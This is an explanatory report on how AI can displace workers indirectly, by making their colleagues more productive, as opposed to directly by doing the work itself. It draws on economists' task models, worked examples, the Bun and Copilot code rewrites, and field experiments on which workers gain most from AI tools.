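# Indirect job displacement by AI: when some workers become more productive and their colleagues are needed less

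## Direct and indirect displacement

Indirect job displacement by artificial intelligence (AI) happens when people lose work because AI has made others in their trade so productive that employers and customers need fewer workers. In direct displacement, which is more familiar, AI does the work itself and replaces the person who used to do it. Both can remove the same number of jobs from a trade, but they differ in who gains, whom people hold responsible and what would bring the work back.

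Public discussion of AI and jobs often starts from exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI could speed up or perform. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that around 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 percent in emerging economies have high exposure. A high score does not mean that those jobs will disappear. It also does not distinguish between workers whom AI replaces and workers whom it speeds up, though speeding up one worker can lead to a colleague losing their job.

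Wiles and Horton (2024), in *Early insights into the labor market effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, made a similar distinction. They described automation as the visible effect, as when someone who needs copy-editing uses a language model (software that produces text) instead of a copy editor. They called the boost to workers who use AI an "indirect effect". They also noted that experiments at the time measured what one person gains from AI in a market where others do not use it, and that nobody yet knew how the market would change once many people did.

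### The terms

A job is a bundle of tasks, and a task is a single activity, such as approving a time sheet. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in Alex Imas's newsletter, gives the example of a project manager who thinks up ideas, gets feedback from the team, puts presentations together and does a good deal of rote work.

AI complements a worker if it raises the value of their labour and substitutes for them if it lowers that value. A project manager who no longer has to deal with time sheets has more time for ideas and becomes worth more to the firm, while a copy editor cannot charge as much once clients can get a passable edit from a chatbot. The same tool can do both within one occupation. Rost and Stephany (2026) point out in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* that AI can complement each junior employee individually while the firm hires fewer juniors because it needs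 fewer of them to produce the same output.

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity customers buy rises when the price falls by one percent. If translators cut their rates by 10 percent and clients order 20 percent more pages, the elasticity is 2. The essay in Imas's newsletter illustrates how elasticity affects jobs. In its example, a firm has ten workers who each make one calculator a day, and then each becomes able to make ten. The firm fires nine of them if customers want roughly as many calculators as before, but hires more if the lower price brings in enough new orders.

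Direct displacement means that a worker loses work because AI now does the tasks that an employer or customer paid that worker to do. For example, a shop owner gets a logo from an image generator and drops the designer. Indirect displacement means that a worker loses work because AI has made other workers in the same trade more productive, so employers or customers need fewer people in that trade. For example, the shop owner drops the designer for a second designer who uses AI and delivers in a third of the time. The second designer is an AI-assisted worker, someone whose output AI raises but who stays in charge of the work. The first is one of that worker's peers, the people who sell the same kind of work, including juniors and people trying to enter the trade.

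### A hundred workers and a hundred orders

Suppose that a hundred workers each make one unit of something a week, and that customers want a hundred units.

Suppose 100 workers each make one unit, and only 100 units are needed. In case A, ten of the workers get an AI tool that triples their output, so they make 30 units. Seventy others make the remaining 70, which leaves twenty workers with nothing to do, even though AI performs none of their tasks alone. In case B, the workers' output doesn't change, but an AI system makes 20 units by itself, and twenty workers lose their jobs.

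| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted workers | 10 people, 30 units | none |
| Other workers | 70 people, 70 units | 80 people, 80 units |
| AI alone | none | 20 units |
| Jobs left | 80 | 80 |
| Paid to workers at $100 a unit | $10,000 | $8,000 |

A tripling of output is well above the gains of 15 to 30 percent that Bengio and colleagues report for most experiments in real workplaces. But a small gain across all workers can reduce the number needed as much as a large gain among a few. If AI raises the output of all hundred workers by 25 percent, eighty of them can fill all the orders. The twenty who leave may then be AI users themselves.

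The last row of the table shows who earns more. If the workers are self-employed and the price stays at $100, the workers in case A still earn $10,000 as a group. Each of the ten AI-assisted workers goes from earning $100 to $300, less the cost of the tool, while the twenty who lose out earn nothing. In case B, nobody in the trade earns more, and $2,000 leaves the trade and goes to the owner of the AI system, or to customers if the AI's units sell for less.

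Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) make the same contrast with electricians in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. An electric cable stripper lets an electrician work faster without shifting any task from people to machines. Labour's share of income hardly changes, though the electrician's pay could rise or fall, because more output can push its price down. A robot that installs the cable takes over tasks, and labour's share falls.

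*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) formalizes this. In its model, the tasks in production lie on a scale from N − 1 to N. Machines do the tasks below a threshold, I, and people do those above it. In the simplest form of the model, labour's share of income equals N − I. If each unit in the example counts as a task, people do every task at first and the share is 1. Case A leaves I unchanged, while Case B raises it by 0.2, so the share falls to 0.8, which corresponds to the $8,000 in the table.

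If the hundred workers are instead employees on fixed salaries, the employer saves twenty salaries in either case, and the ten AI-assisted workers may get none of the gain unless they can bargain for it.

Blame is also likely to differ, because a worker who leaves in case B can see the system that took over, while one who leaves in case A sees a colleague who stayed or a rival who quoted a lower price. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, including a man who had left graphic design and gave an account of this kind. Designers in his circle had an unwritten rule against making a logo for less than five dollars, but the rule collapsed and logos went for one to three dollars. He first blamed inexperienced newcomers who underbid, and only then template websites and AI. This is one person's reading of one market, but it shows how workers can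 blame AI less when they lose work directly to another person.

In case A, more orders would bring the jobs back. With 120 orders instead of 100, the ten AI-assisted workers make 30 units and ninety peers make the rest, so everyone has work again. Fewer jobs return if the returning peers also get the tool, because about seven of them could then fill the twenty extra orders. Still, every additional order takes some human labour, and the returning workers already know the trade. Whether customers will buy that much more depends on the elasticity of demand.

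More orders may do nothing for employment in case B. They would help if the AI system could make only 20 units, but a system that can make 20 can often make 40. Acemoglu and colleagues observe that demand for cable installation could soar once robots made it cheap, but electricians would still not get that work back. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, employment can recover through extra demand for tasks that machines cannot yet do, together with the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage. They estimate that from 1947 to 1987 automation lowered demand for labour in the United States by 0.48 percent a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017, automation lowered it by 0.70 percent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.35 percent. New tasks also need not go to the people who lost the old ones. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative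 AI on Labor Markets* (2026) includes a warning that new jobs may arise in other industries or places.

### Three routes to indirect displacement

The twenty peers in Case A could lose their work inside a firm or in an open market, and the losses could fall on equals or on juniors.

In the simplest case of indirect displacement, AI speeds up a group of employees, the amount of work stays the same, and the employer lets some of them go or stops replacing those who leave. Bengio and colleagues note that firms in this position may cut jobs or wages if demand does not expand. Jason Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, a body of about 35 people that advises the president, from 2013 to early 2017. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he says he believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did in those years. This is a judgement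 with almost no data behind it, and many of his former colleagues disliked it. It also concerns only the council's past output, and Furman thinks the more important question is whether a council with AI should keep its staff and attempt more.

Workers can also lose work without any manager deciding it, when the strongest sellers take customers from the rest. A freelancer or firm that uses AI can take on more orders or charge less, and competitors then get fewer enquiries. Hasan describes the freelancers in the study as being in an "adoption bind", in which each adopts AI to stay competitive, but rivals and customers have the tools too, and the going rate for the work falls. The evidence is thin so far. Three of the 30 freelancers described price pressure directly, none thought their own use of AI had lowered their prices, and Hasan offers the bind as a proposition to test. The most skilled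 sellers don't always win, either. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) finds that on the freelance platform Upwork, price came to matter more to clients, and workers' skills and experience less, in the kinds of work more exposed to AI.

The remaining route is delegation. In law firms, consultancies and research offices, seniors have long supplied judgement and supervision while juniors carried out the work. Rost and Stephany describe how seniors can instead hand that work to AI and supervise its output. In Hasan's study, a web developer at a software company said that junior positions had disappeared and that one senior graphic designer could now do the work of four people.

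These routes overlap in practice. Furman's ten-person council is a smaller team largely because its senior people would delegate work to AI. Rost and Stephany also caution that different mechanisms can produce much the same fall in junior employment, which makes the mechanisms hard to tell apart in hiring data.

### Cases on the line

Direct and indirect displacement are hard to tell apart when senior workers can delegate a junior colleague's tasks to AI. In the 1990s Furman was a junior member of the same council and wrote short analyses, tracked economic data, drafted reports and helped with speeches. Furman now thinks that AI could do 95 percent of that job under the direction of Joseph Stiglitz and Janet Yellen, the senior economists in charge at the time. The other 5 percent was looking after Stiglitz on trips. If AI had cost Furman that job, would the loss have been direct or indirect?

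There is a good case for calling it direct, because software takes over analyses and drafts that a person used to produce. This fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's definition of a displacement effect, in which capital takes over tasks that labour used to perform. Their definition makes no exception for tasks that a senior colleague supervises. The junior would find the experience hard to tell from case B.

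The junior economist's displacement could be called indirect because AI would let each senior economist produce more analysis with less help from juniors. Stiglitz or Yellen would still have to choose the question, notice the figure that looks wrong and defend the conclusion in a meeting. Furman says a council run this way "is not complete automation", although AI would do most of the implementation.

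Both readings fit the facts because, as Acemoglu and colleagues note, a task can be defined broadly or narrowly. If the task is writing a first draft on wage growth, AI has taken it over, but if it is advising the president on wage growth, a person still does it with a faster tool. Economics has no natural way to decide how broadly to define a task, so it cannot settle which reading is right.

This report adopts the convention that a job loss is indirect if a human in the same trade must still direct the work, and direct if not. Directing the work means deciding what the AI should produce, and checking and correcting the result with a practitioner's knowledge. A customer who types a request into a chatbot does not direct the work in this sense, and neither does a manager from another field who signs off on the output. A supervisor whom the firm could remove without lowering quality does not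 make a job loss indirect.

By this rule, Furman's first job would be an indirect loss, and so would the jobs of the junior designers whose senior colleague now does the work of four. The copy editor whose client uses a language model instead suffers a direct loss. Some projects are split between the client and a developer. The same web developer told Hasan that clients often build 60 to 70 percent of the software with AI, get stuck, and then need a fairly senior developer for the rest. Because no developer directs the part the client builds, the work developers lose there is a direct loss.

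Delegation to AI is classed here as indirect displacement mainly because it resembles case A in most of the respects that matter. The senior's labour gains in value, the junior can identify a person who stopped hiring, and additional orders still require people from the trade. The resemblance is weakest on the last point, because new orders may create work for seniors without reopening the junior posts. A drawback of this convention is that it counts as indirect some losses that Acemoglu and Restrepo would include under displacement, so their estimates do not translate directly into these terms.

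How often a human must direct the work depends on the task. Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. Some managers, chosen at random, read that the tasks were standardised, while the others read that the tasks called for professional judgement and independent problem-solving. Managers who read about the harder tasks were less willing to use AI in place of an entry-level hire, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. They also attached more importance to human oversight of the AI's output, but by only 0.15 points, so a task's complexity is a poor guide on its own to whether a job loss is direct or indirect. The loss of the same junior post would also change from indirect to direct if AI became able to produce the council's memos with no economist directing it.

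## Four views of where AI's job losses will come from

People who study or build AI disagree about which kind of displacement will eliminate more jobs, and some doubt that either will eliminate many. Some expect a few AI-assisted workers to displace their colleagues. Others expect AI to take over tasks outright, leaving little need for AI-assisted workers. A more hopeful group thinks growing demand and freed time will absorb the productivity gains. Two researchers have drawn attention to newcomers who can enter a trade with AI's help. A few people hold more than one of these views.

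### A few AI-assisted workers displace their colleagues

Jason Furman began making the case for this view in an interview with the reporter Neil Irwin for *AI economic research is getting really good* (Irwin, 2026). He said that if he were running the White House Council of Economic Advisers again and had to choose between today's AI systems and 20 staff who had doctorates or would go on to earn them, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems". In an essay that November, Furman wrote that this may have understated the case, and estimated that about ten people with AI could do most of what 35 did.

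The 35 included about ten senior economists, many of them professors on leave, and about ten junior staff, many of them in or headed for doctoral programs. While Furman was chair, they wrote dozens of reports, on subjects such as competition between firms and male employment, and advised on Medicare payments and criminal justice. Furman thinks AI could now do most of the analysis and drafting, leaving a smaller staff to attend meetings, talk to the press and Congress, and seek out economists who could challenge their ideas. He does not think AI could do the work alone, or with only the chair directing it.

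Furman does not claim that the ten would be the most talented of the 35. He thinks AI could have replaced him as a junior but not as chair. A chair spends most of the day briefing the president, testifying and making speeches, while a junior mostly writes analysis on a computer and emails it to someone, as some senior economists also do. He contrasts the council with the National Economic Council, a White House office that hires similar people but spends more of its time running meetings and building coalitions. He thinks most juniors there are probably safer than more senior staff at the Council of Economic Advisers.

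Irwin (2026) collected replies from other economists in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*. Anna Wong, chief US economist at Bloomberg, found it "very, very empowering" that a senior person no longer has to depend on anyone. Claudia Sahm, formerly of the Federal Reserve, answered that Furman's staff had gone on to found a research centre and run economic policy at the Treasury, which no model does. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, disputed the premise. In his experience, officials want to know how a jobs report fits the president's agenda and that day's trip to Iowa, and AI is bad at judging an audience. Furman also leaves that work to people, so they partly disagree about how much of it there is. If most of the council's analysis needs such tailoring, ten people may be too few.

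Software offers more concrete cases. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. He wanted to move its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that made Bun crash. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works at Anthropic, and he did it in 11 days with the company's model Claude, using about $165,000 of computing at list prices.

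Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in one language should carry over to the other, then tried the procedure on three of the 1,448 files. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude ran at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for errors. Sumner mostly monitored the output and, when something went wrong, changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. The finished version passed Bun's whole test suite but introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed.

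GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs Copilot, its coding agent, took more people than the publicity implied. An agent is an AI system that carries out a long series of steps by itself. Stephen Toub, the engineer who led the work, describes it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). The new version has more than 800,000 lines. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the rewrite cost about $120,000 in computing and took three weeks of Toub's own time, spread over three and a half months. Toub thinks it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

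GitHub advertised its migration of the Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true in a narrow sense, since teammates reviewed the code and built the connections that let other programs use it. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) notes that the changes went in as 128 batches with human review, although nobody read every line.

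Rewrites suit agents unusually well because the old program already shows what the new one should do, and tests can confirm that the new one works the same way. Engineer's Codex points out that a new product is harder, because nobody can specify in advance how its interface should feel. The two projects are good evidence that one engineer can now do a team's work on some tasks, but not that jobs were lost, since neither company would have paid a team to do the rewrite by hand.

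### AI takes over the tasks outright

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and would bet "pretty strongly" against new jobs making up for all the losses. The economist Anton Korinek thinks labour could become optional for the economy if developers succeed in building AI with general human abilities. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, places both among "the alarmed" and sets out their reasoning. Earlier technologies improved over decades, affected particular sectors and left people clear roles, such as operating the machines. AI has improved within a few years and threatens junior workers in many fields at once, so those who lose a job may find few openings elsewhere.

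In Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, this kind of takeover lowers labour's share of income through the displacement effect, but a productivity effect raises demand for the tasks that people still do. Firms adopt the machine because it is cheaper, so prices fall and customers buy more or spend the savings on something else. New tasks for people can also offset the loss.

Workers' total pay equals the value of output multiplied by labour's share. In the earlier example where AI took over 20 of 100 units, that share fell to 0.8. For workers to earn the original $10,000 in total, the value of output would have to rise 25 percent, to $12,500. AI that is only slightly cheaper than people will not bring that much growth. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies", because they displace workers without making anyone much richer.

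Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one employee to oversee them. Output per worker rises, but three jobs disappear, and cheaper checkouts do not make people buy many more groceries.

The case for this view has grown stronger as agents have become able to finish long tasks alone. A chatbot that answers one question at a time leaves a person to decide what comes next, carry results from one step to another and catch mistakes. An agent that works for hours takes over those steps too, which are much of what a person assisted by AI contributes. Furman built an engine that turns a short prompt into an economics paper in two to ten hours, and he says AI can write decent papers with basically no human input. In the Bun rewrite, Claude did the reviewing as well as the writing. A supporter of this view could describe that as automation with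 one supervisor, whose job may be automated next.

OpenAI's test GDPval measures how well AI does whole pieces of professional work. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and take an experienced professional seven hours on average. Tawil reports that on a subset of 220 tasks, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, as equal to or better than a human's 83 percent of the time. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that take people several days, and in the same month the best system matched the human standard on only 4.17 percent of them. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested.

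In the extreme case, AI can do everything. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture for graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compares two economies. In the first, some tasks still need people. With one kind of worker instead of several, output is

Y = Q^(1 − α) × L^α

where Q is computing power, L is the amount of labour and α is the share of tasks that only people can do. An extra worker adds αY/L to output. As computing power grows, output grows, and each worker becomes more valuable, because human labour is the bottleneck. In the second economy computers can do every task, and output is

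Y = A × (Q + κL)

where κ is the amount of computing that one worker's labour saves and A is the output from each unit of computing. An extra worker now adds Aκ, and this stays the same however rich the economy becomes. There is still plenty of work, but it hardly matters whether people do it.

The task model does not predict how soon any of this will happen. Acemoglu expects slow change, and Tawil lists him with "the patient", who think AI will take decades to spread through the economy. They argue that AI is not yet reliable enough. Even if a system is right 99 percent of the time, someone may still have to check everything it produces. If checking requires a practitioner's knowledge, the checker is an AI-assisted worker, and any jobs their colleagues lose as a result are indirect losses.

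### Growing demand and freed time absorb the gains

Casey Mulligan served on the Council of Economic Advisers in President Trump's first term and is now chief economist at the Department of Health and Human Services. He replied to Furman that he had built AI tools at two federal offices and that "we needed more economists rather than fewer". He said the tools made research quicker and better, so colleagues asked for more of it. Irwin connects this to the Jevons paradox, the idea that a labour-saving tool can raise demand for labour.

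The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan expect much the same across the whole economy. Andreessen writes that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will". They point out that new technologies have created more jobs than they destroyed in the past. About 60 percent of American jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Economists such as David Autor and Erik Brynjolfsson think job growth on this scale is possible but depends on whether firms build AI that gives people new things to do and whether workers get help learning new skills. Tawil counts all four among "the excited".

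The argument from freed time concerns what happens inside a job. Suppose a hundred employees each spend two days a week on a task, and AI halves the time it takes. Each employee saves a day a week, and the total saved equals the working time of twenty people. The employer could dismiss twenty employees or use the time for work that nobody had time to do before. Companies that sell AI tools to sales departments promise the second outcome. In Tawil's account, the software takes over prospecting and mass emails so that sales staff can tailor their pitches and look after promising customers.

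Firms can also use new tools to make new things. Tawil cites a study of Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018. Their employment rose by 23 percent because they used the machines to make products such as specialised pistons and enter new markets, rather than to replace workers. Firms that were already growing may have been more likely to buy machines. The machines were also welding robots and laser cutters, so the result may not apply to AI in offices.

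Money that customers save can also create work. If legal advice gets cheaper, a client may buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, such as a holiday. Lawyers' jobs depend on clients buying more legal advice, but either kind of spending can sustain total employment. AI may also lower costs enough to make more businesses worth starting, and some of those will hire.

The software rewrites fit this view better than they fit Furman's. Sumner says that without AI the team would never have rewritten Bun and would have gone on fixing bugs one at a time. Toub makes the same point about Copilot, saying a rewrite of that size "wasn't affordable before agents". Many companies have a long list of such tasks. Engineer's Codex imagines an engineer who can now fix 10 to 20 minor annoyances in the week it once took to fix one, which makes the whole list worth tackling.

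Firms can attempt much more work while needing only slightly more people, as the Bun rewrite shows. It took one engineer 11 days, and Sumner estimates that it would have taken one engineer three years at the old pace. At that rate, customers would have to want about a hundred times as many rewrites to keep the same number of engineers busy with them. Most engineering has sped up far less.

Demand will also differ between trades. Autor has called the demand for health care, education and computer code almost limitless. Tawil doubts that firms would become twice as litigious if lawyers cost half as much. He adds that farming lost most of its workers because productivity grew far faster than demand for food.

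### Newcomers press established workers

Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, consider a threat to established workers from people with less expertise, rather than from stars. They define expertise as the specialised knowledge that a task requires. It makes workers more productive and keeps out competitors who lack it. A doctor who can diagnose a rare disease earns well partly because the diagnosis is valuable and partly because few other people can make it. If AI lets a nurse make the same diagnosis, patients get more care, but the doctor's skill is no longer scarce.

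Whether automation makes a job harder or easier to enter depends on which tasks it removes. Forty years ago, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine record-keeping that computers were about to take over. Accounting software removed the filing and simple arithmetic but left the difficult reconciliations, so the job required more expertise and fewer people qualified for it. Inventory work came to require less expertise because inventory systems and handheld scanners took over the tracking and pricing that had needed training, leaving people to count items and stock shelves.

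| | Change in wages | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | +39% | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | −13% | +175% |

Autor and Thompson argue that automation changes how many people can do a job as well as how much work there is. When it removes the expert tasks, more people qualify, so employment can rise while wages fall. Fewer people qualify when it removes the simple tasks, and those who do can charge more. The usual task model doesn't explain why wages and employment can move in opposite directions, because they would fall together if automation only reduced the amount of work.

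They tested this on 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured how much expertise each task needed by how specialised the vocabulary in its description was, reasoning that common words suggest common skills. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between occupations), its wages rose by 18 percent and its employment fell. These results are averages across occupations, and other things were changing too. For example, online shopping created many warehouse jobs in those years, so easier entry is probably not the only reason the number of inventory clerks grew so much.

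Autor and Thompson expect AI to open some professions to more workers. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants could take on diagnoses now reserved for doctors and earn more, while doctors' pay might fall. Patients in rural areas that struggle to attract specialists would benefit. Doctors' associations will surely try to prevent this, so the outcome depends on licensing law as well as technology. In his lecture, Autor gives ride-hail driving as an example of a job where technology removed the need for expertise but people still do the work.

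Autor and Thompson's prediction for software is more mixed, because the same task can be expert work for one person and routine for another. Writing basic code distracts senior engineers from designing systems, so AI makes them more valuable, but it was the skill employers paid juniors for. Autor and Thompson expect entry-level pay to fall, but think entry-level employment could rise as people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical training enter the field. Furman and Sahm worry instead that junior posts will disappear. Autor and Thompson accept that somebody must train the next generation, and suggest that apprenticeships or something like medical residencies could do it if employers stop.

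Pressure from newcomers only partly fits the definition of indirect displacement. An established designer who loses clients to a beginner with an image generator has lost work to an AI-assisted worker. But the trade may employ more people than before, and much of the loss to established workers comes as lower pay, so the trade could look healthy from employment figures alone.

### Where the views part

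The table shows what each view implies about four questions. Most entries are simplifications, because people who hold the same view do not always agree.

| View | Who gains most? | Does work concentrate on the best? | Does demand grow enough? | How long is the assisted human needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few AI-assisted workers displace colleagues | People who direct work or deal with others | It concentrates on fewer people, who may not be the best | No | For a long time, but in smaller numbers |
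| AI takes over tasks | Owners of AI systems, and customers | At most for a while | Not for human labour | Not for long |
| Demand and freed time absorb the gains | Workers and customers generally | Not enough to cost many jobs | Yes | For a long time |
| Newcomers press established workers | People with less expertise | No, it spreads out | It may, but pay can still fall | Long enough for newcomers to enter |

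Who gains most may depend on whether AI acts alone or only gives advice. Autor teaches a model by the economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs in which less knowledgeable workers handle routine problems and pass the hard ones to an expert. The expert's time limits how many workers they can support. If each worker asks two questions a week and each question takes an hour to answer, an expert with forty hours a week can support twenty workers.

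AI that works independently can take the workers' places. Experts then support machines, which are cheap to copy, and the least knowledgeable people have to compete with those machines and lose access to the best experts. AI that only advises helps the least knowledgeable people by giving them cheap expert advice, but it competes with human experts. Total output is lower than with independent AI because the advisory AI cannot do any of the work by itself.

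The model could explain why early studies of chatbots found that weaker workers gained most, while the rewrites of Bun and Copilot seem to favour experienced engineers. In his lecture slides, Autor calls the model "formally elegant" but "profoundly reductive" and its relevance unclear. People differ in more than how much they know, and Furman's ten would keep their jobs largely because they are persuasive.

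Even if AI helps weaker workers most, the strongest could still end up with more of the work. A beginner whose output doubles may remain far behind an expert whose output rises by half. The outcome depends on whether customers will accept the beginner's work as a substitute and how many customers the expert can now serve. The superstar effect, in which technology lets the most talented people serve many more customers, would concentrate work among them.

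Autor's lecture also shows that when mid-skilled workers in a trade improve, who is hurt can depend on how the work is divided. If workers can move between tasks, those who improve mostly take tasks from less skilled workers. If each customer or employer needs exactly one person, as a hospital might need one head surgeon, they compete more closely with the most skilled. Both groups could be right about their own trades, and a study of a single platform or firm cannot settle the question for every trade.

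Mulligan and Furman were both describing government economists, and they differ most clearly on demand for the economists' work. They may agree about how much AI speeds it up. Furman asks how many people it would take to produce what the council produced before, while Mulligan describes offices where others wanted more research once it took less work to produce. The outcome depends on who is paying. A budget committee may want the same reports for less money, while a president may want more advice.

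How long an assisted human is needed affects all the other questions. Autor and Thompson recall that in chess and Go, a human and a computer together, known as a "centaur", could for a short period beat either one alone. Computers soon improved so much that the human had nothing to add. Autor and Thompson think customer service may be changing in the same way. But games have fixed rules and winning is the only aim, whereas somebody has to decide the purpose of a report for the president. People may also keep preferring a human therapist or judge, however good the alternative becomes. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work for a living in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less certain about 2040 and 2050.

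## Which workers gain most from AI: the field experiments

Economists and software researchers have run many trials comparing workers who get an AI tool with others who do the same work without it. In most of the early trials, the newest or weakest workers gained most. In later trials, especially in software, experienced or stronger workers sometimes gained most instead. Which group gains most affects whether established workers have more to fear from newcomers or from their strongest colleagues.

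### Trials in which weaker workers gained most

A much-cited 2023 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond covered 5,179 customer support agents at a firm that introduced an AI assistant gradually, so some agents had it before others. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats. The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a group not affected, or not yet affected. In *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, testimony to a US Senate committee, Rinehart (2026) reports that agents with the assistant resolved 14 percent more issues an hour on average. Novice and lower-skilled agents resolved about 34 percent more. In the version of the study published in 2025, the gain for less experienced agents is 30 percent, according to Lichtinger's *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*. The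 most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond think the assistant spread the best agents' habits because its developers had trained it on past conversations. If so, the best agents unknowingly helped build a tool that brought their colleagues closer to their level, which is nearly the reverse of a superstar effect.

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang tested ChatGPT in 2023 on 453 college-educated professionals, who did writing tasks typical of their occupations. Those randomly given access to ChatGPT finished in about 40 percent less time, and their work was 18 percent better on average. People who had scored poorly on an earlier task improved most.

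Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran their trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 realistic business tasks that suited the AI of the time, consultants who used AI completed 12.2 percent more tasks and worked 25.1 percent faster. The quality of their work rose by about 43 percent for those who had performed in the bottom half beforehand and by 17 percent for those in the top half. The bottom half may still have scored lower than the top half with AI. For example, if the two groups had scored 4 and 6 out of 10 without it, they would have scored about 5.7 and 7 with it.

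These three studies used models from 2023 or earlier, so their effect sizes are mostly of historical interest. Each also covered people in one firm or with similar schooling. For *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues recruited a more varied group of 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45. Everyone did the same business problem-solving task, some with an AI assistant and some without.

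Without AI, participants with more education scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than those with less. The gap fell to 0.139 with AI, about a quarter as large. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen person with more education would outscore one with less about 65% of the time without AI and 54% of the time with it. The education gap persisted in a follow-up exercise without the assistant, so AI had reduced differences in people's output much more than differences in their ability.

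Speed and quality do not always improve for the same people. In a trial at the National Bank of Slovakia, which Rinehart describes, lower-skilled employees improved most in quality, while higher-skilled employees mainly saved time. Saving a senior economist's time might let a bank employ fewer people, which better reports from a junior economist do not do by themselves. In a 2023 trial, by contrast, law students who used GPT-4 all got faster, the least skilled most of all, and the quality of their legal reasoning improved only slightly and inconsistently.

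### Trials in which stronger workers gained most

The most striking evidence that the best workers gain more from AI turned out to be unreliable. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper described a large American company that had supposedly given an AI tool to more than a thousand materials scientists at randomly chosen times. It claimed that the top scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, because the top scientists were better at judging which of the AI's suggestions to pursue.

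Well-known economists praised the paper, and journalists and researchers cited it widely. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the site that hosted it and from the journal that was considering it. The paper is therefore not evidence for its claims, although it may still be true that judgement matters more once AI supplies suggestions.

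A trial in Kenya offers some support for that idea. Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 entrepreneurs, whose businesses ranged from farms and restaurants to clothing shops and internet cafés, according to Columbia Business School. They gave half of them a business adviser based on GPT-4 and followed everyone for five months. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. But entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse because of the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15 percent better.

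The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they chose and carried out different pieces of it. A support agent can send the reply suggested on the screen and soon learn from the customer whether it worked. A restaurant owner who asks how to attract more customers may get several reasonable ideas and has to work out which one suits the restaurant, and a bad choice can cost money for weeks.

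The estimates for each group are less certain than the difference between them. In an earlier version of their paper, Otis and colleagues estimated the loss among low performers at about 8 percent. The trial tested an early AI assistant that could only give advice, and an agent that set prices or kept the accounts might help a struggling business more.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues found another limit in their trial of consultants. They chose one complex managerial problem because it was beyond what AI could then do, and consultants who used AI were 19 percent less likely to solve it than those who worked without it. The same tool improved their work on other tasks, so consultants had to know when to rely on it.

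Trials may have made AI look more equalising than it is because they tend to use simple tasks. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the experiments and rated tasks on how much knowledge and context they need, how clear the goal is and how far the parts depend on each other. More than 70 percent of the experiments used simple tasks, on which novices tend to gain more. The evidence was mixed on whether weaker or stronger workers gain more on complex tasks.

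### Coding tools, from autocomplete to agents

Coding tools have changed several times while researchers were studying them. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types, was the first to spread widely. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked developers to build a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those who had GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, finished 55.8 percent faster than those without it.

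Three later trials, at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, covered 4,867 developers. Those with a coding assistant completed about 26 percent more tasks. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a case study that also reviews earlier research, reports that most of this gain went to juniors. Senior developers who knew their code well got little or no measurable benefit.

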